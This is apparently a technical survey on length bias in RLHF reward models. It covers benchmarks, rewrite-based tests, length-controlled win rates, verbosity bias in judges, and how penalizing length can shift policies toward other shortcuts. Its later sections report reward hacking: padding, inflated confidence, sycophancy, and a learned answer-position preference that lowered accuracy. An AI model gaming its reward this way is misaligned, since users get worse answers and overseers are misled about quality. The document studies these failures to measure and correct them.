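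A high score doesn't rule out other biases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model in the Skywork series, has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1%. But *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tests 12 kinds of bias, lists it among the strong models that remain highly susceptible to several of them.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those with very low scores produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models helped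 little because they came from a different base model than the policy. These comparisons concern general performance, which a reward model can improve while still favoring length.

There is less evidence for the other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. Across math, coding and safety tasks, the correlation with policy performance was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, but with so few models neither figure is clearly different from zero. More relevant here, reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat tended to produce policies that lost less of their score when another benchmark controlled for style, although this finding rests on the same four models.

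### Planted phrases and flat curves

Several of the earlier experiments planted a phrase in the training data, which has the advantage that the experimenters know the phrase is spurious. But a reward model that ignores the phrase may still favor length. A fixed phrase is also easier to remove than length, because it always looks the same and removing it loses no information that helps predict quality.

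Another common check plots average reward against length. A flat line looks reassuring, but it can hide a bias if longer responses are worse. Suppose a model's reward is the quality of a response plus 1 point per 100 words:

| Words | Average quality | Length bonus | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A plot of reward against response length can be flat even if adding 100 words of padding to any response raises its reward by a point. This happens when the longer responses score lower for other reasons, which cancels the effect of length. The flat length curve that Yang and colleagues reported for CausalRM therefore doesn't rule out a length bias. A rising line doesn't prove bias either, since the longer responses may be better.

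Pooling responses to different prompts can also make a reward model look biased toward length when it isn't. Suppose a factual question has responses of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 0, and an essay prompt has responses of 300 and 400 words, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but the best straight line through all four points rises by 1.2 points per 100 words. If a developer subtracts that line, the pooled correlation falls to zero, but the correction creates a bias against length, because the longer response to each prompt now scores 1.2 points below the shorter one.

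Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the post-hoc calibration of Huang and colleagues to five reward models. The calibration would have looked successful if they had measured only the pooled correlation, whose average size on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the four newer models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. On grade-school math, the correlations within prompts ended up positive for all five models and stronger than before for the four newer ones. One model's accuracy in best-of-N selection on math fell by 3.6 points.

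### Rewriting a response twice

A more direct test changes the length of a response and compares the two rewards. The difficulty, as with Crome's rewrites, is that a language model told to change one thing will change others. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when the instructions say to leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. If $y$ is a short response to prompt $x$, and $\mathrm{Re}$ stands for the rewriter, they estimate the effect of length as

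$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, \text{long})\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, \text{long}), \text{short})\big)$$

Both texts in this comparison come from the rewriter, so its side effects should cancel. For example, suppose extra length raises the reward by 0.2, and going through the rewriter lowers it by 0.5 because the text becomes blander:

| Version | Effect of length | Effect of rewriting | Reward |
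|---|---|---|---|
| Original, short | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Rewritten as long | +0.2 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| Rewritten again as short | 0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

The naive comparison, between the original and its rewrite, gives 4.7 − 5.0 = −0.3, so the reward model seems to penalize length. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 4.7 − 4.5 = +0.2. For a response that starts out long, the naive comparison gives 5.2 − 4.5 = +0.7, which is too high, while comparing the two rewrites still gives +0.2.

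The method assumes that the side effects follow the same distribution whether the rewriter lengthens or shortens the response, so they can't accumulate. If the second rewrite lowered the score by another 0.5 points, the final version would score 4.0 and the estimate would be +0.7. Reber and colleagues also assume that the side effects and the length contribute separately to the reward, so that correcting a typo adds as much to the reward of a long response as to that of a short one. They prove that the estimate is unbiased under these assumptions, but present the proof only as showing that the approach can work.

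The first assumption is hard to meet for length. Suppose the rewriter adds a useful example, worth 1 point, whenever it lengthens a response and removes the example whenever it shortens one. The estimate would then be +1.2. This is closer to a total effect of length than to a controlled direct effect, and it doesn't show that the model rewards padding. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the rewriter's instructions, and someone has to read the rewrites to check what changed.

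### What RATE found

Reber and colleagues first tested the method by estimating how much the first letter of a film review affects the reward, which they knew should be close to zero. They added typos to reviews that begin with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive comparison of an original with its rewrite gave an increasingly negative estimate, because the rewriter removed the typos. A simple comparison of average rewards also gave an increasingly negative estimate. The double rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

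In a second test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length while making long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The effect estimated by comparing averages changed sharply as this correlation grew. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted with the correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate did not.

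Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time. Length had a much smaller effect than the comparison of averages suggested, and they conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of how people measured it. The developers of one model had tried to remove length bias from an earlier one. RATE indicated that the newer model had improved less than it first appeared, and that it might have started to penalize complexity.

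This conclusion applies to those models and not to the ones from 2023. In one of Singhal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the 2023 models more than doubled the length of their responses. An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects on different types of prompt cancelling out, so a careful test would report the effect for each type. Reber and colleagues estimate the effects of lengthening short responses and shortening long ones separately. The effect of lengthening matters more for a policy that might learn to pad its responses.

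RATE can test both conditions if the experimenter runs it once for length and once for an attribute that should matter, such as helpfulness. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. But RATE measures only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these effects carry over to a policy trained on the reward.

### Small edits that should not change the ranking

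The reWordBench test edits both responses in a RewardBench pair, and sometimes the prompt, in ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Its 28 edits include paraphrasing, adding typos, putting quotation marks around the text, and adding comments to code. Wu and colleagues look mainly at how the reward model ranks the two responses, rather than at their scores, because an edit can justify a lower score. For example, putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response makes it uglier, but both responses get the same edit.

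All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and on some edits they did worse than chance. Of the seven models that output a score, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead on 18 of the 28 edits. Some edits hardly affected the rankings but changed the rewards drastically, which could still make reinforcement learning unstable.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty on the difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it:

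$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The table gives accuracy before and after the edits.

| | Ordinary | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
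| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty makes the drop in accuracy smaller in every category, partly because the model starts from a lower accuracy. On Safety, the model is less accurate with the penalty than without it, both before and after the edits, so the smaller drop isn't an improvement. In the other three categories, the penalty does improve accuracy on the edited pairs. Wu and colleagues also argue for measuring both the drop and the accuracy, since a perfectly robust model of low quality would be useless.

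Most of the gains were on edits that were not in the training data. On Chat Hard, the loss from paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 points against 6.4), while the average loss from the other edits fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. The penalty may therefore work by making the model less sensitive to wording in general.

Edits that add typos or quotation marks to both responses are a poor test for length bias in particular. A reward equal to the number of words would keep nearly all of its rankings, because the longer response almost always stays longer. Exposing this bias requires an edit that changes the length of only one response.

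### Length-controlled win rates

A trained policy provides evidence that tests of the reward model alone cannot. The simplest measure is the policy's average response length, but shorter responses aren't necessarily better, so we also need to check whether they are good.

AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, also a version of GPT-4. The result depends heavily on response length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) found that the reference model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

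Their correction fits a regression to the judge's decisions. For a model $m$, a reference model $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models. The middle term depends on the difference between the lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh ensures that each further increase in the difference has less effect. The last term accounts for instructions that suit one model better. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

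Suppose $\theta_m - \theta_b = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.5$, and ignore the instruction term. If the model's responses are one standard deviation longer than the reference model's, the length term is 0.38, and the model wins 64% of the time. Removing the length term gives the length-controlled win rate, 55%.

With this correction, the reference model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction works for ranking chatbots, although the votes may also have a length bias.

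AlpacaEval's length correction estimates a direct effect from ordinary, unedited responses, so it can lower the score of a model whose longer responses win because they cover more. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction also requires every model to have written both long and short responses, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. Otherwise, the regression extrapolates to lengths the model never produced. A policy whose responses have become uniformly short after training on a debiased reward could violate this requirement.

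Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters except where they were good and close to the reference length. The regression then attributed the losses to short length, which raised the win rate from an ordinary 3.7% to a length-controlled 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, which is more than three times the ordinary rate.

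### The judge may share the bias

AlpacaEval and most comparisons between policies use a language model as the judge, which may itself score padded responses higher. Recent studies differ on how common this bias still is.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, and suggests that the problem has shrunk substantially over two generations of models. It used one set of instructions and one fixed definition of a length difference, and warns against generalizing. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which counts how often rewriting a response flips a verdict, found verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. Bias toward a response's position had almost disappeared from the same judges.

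The direction of the bias also varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on responses with added filler. Three favored the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude favored the shorter version at −0.12. All five usually chose the longer response when the shorter one was missing content. A judge can therefore choose the more complete response and still favor filler, so testing it only on truncated responses would miss the bias.

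A policy that writes less will look better or worse depending on the judge. A win with both Claude and a judge that favors filler is much more convincing than a win with either alone. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they can't test the policy on other kinds of questions.

Judges may also favor their own writing. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges and found some self-preference, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Claude 3 Opus, for example, still ranked a version of GPT-4 above itself.

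### When another shortcut takes over

The best direct evidence that removing one shortcut can lead to another is Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a per-token penalty, mentioned earlier. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps, with four runs at each strength of penalty. Compared with no penalty, the strongest one had these effects:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
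| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and neither did how often it gave in when a user disagreed. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen nothing wrong.

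Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The experiment only partly supports that interpretation. Hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" use tokens, so a length penalty discourages them directly, even if the reward model doesn't favor confidence. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point loss of accuracy, which may have other causes. The harm is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A weaker length penalty might be enough if the penalty itself removes the hedges, whereas a reward model that favors confidence needs a separate correction.

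Penalizing length could create a new shortcut in some settings by favoring responses that side with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, they found no clear increase in sycophancy in their training experiment.

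They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. This is because the outcome depends on the policy. Suppose a corrected reward model ignores length but still scores a confident tone slightly higher. If a policy rarely varies its tone, training mainly improves its content. But if a policy can easily sound more confident without being more accurate, training makes it do so. The benchmark score is the same in both cases because it comes from the same reward model and the same responses.

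A developer can tell these cases apart by measuring the policy's responses with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two unrelated starting policies, and tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. This can only rule out a shift to one of the tracked features. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained policy improved, but did not show what happened to the other features.

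It is less clear how these problems develop under stronger optimization, since 600 steps is a fairly short run. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on math questions in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Susceptible models soon began choosing option A far too often on questions without the pattern, and many became less accurate. The preference was not simply left over from the original models, and its strength varied widely between models. A test of the policy before training would have missed most of this preference, so developers need to repeat their tests on new responses as training proceeds.
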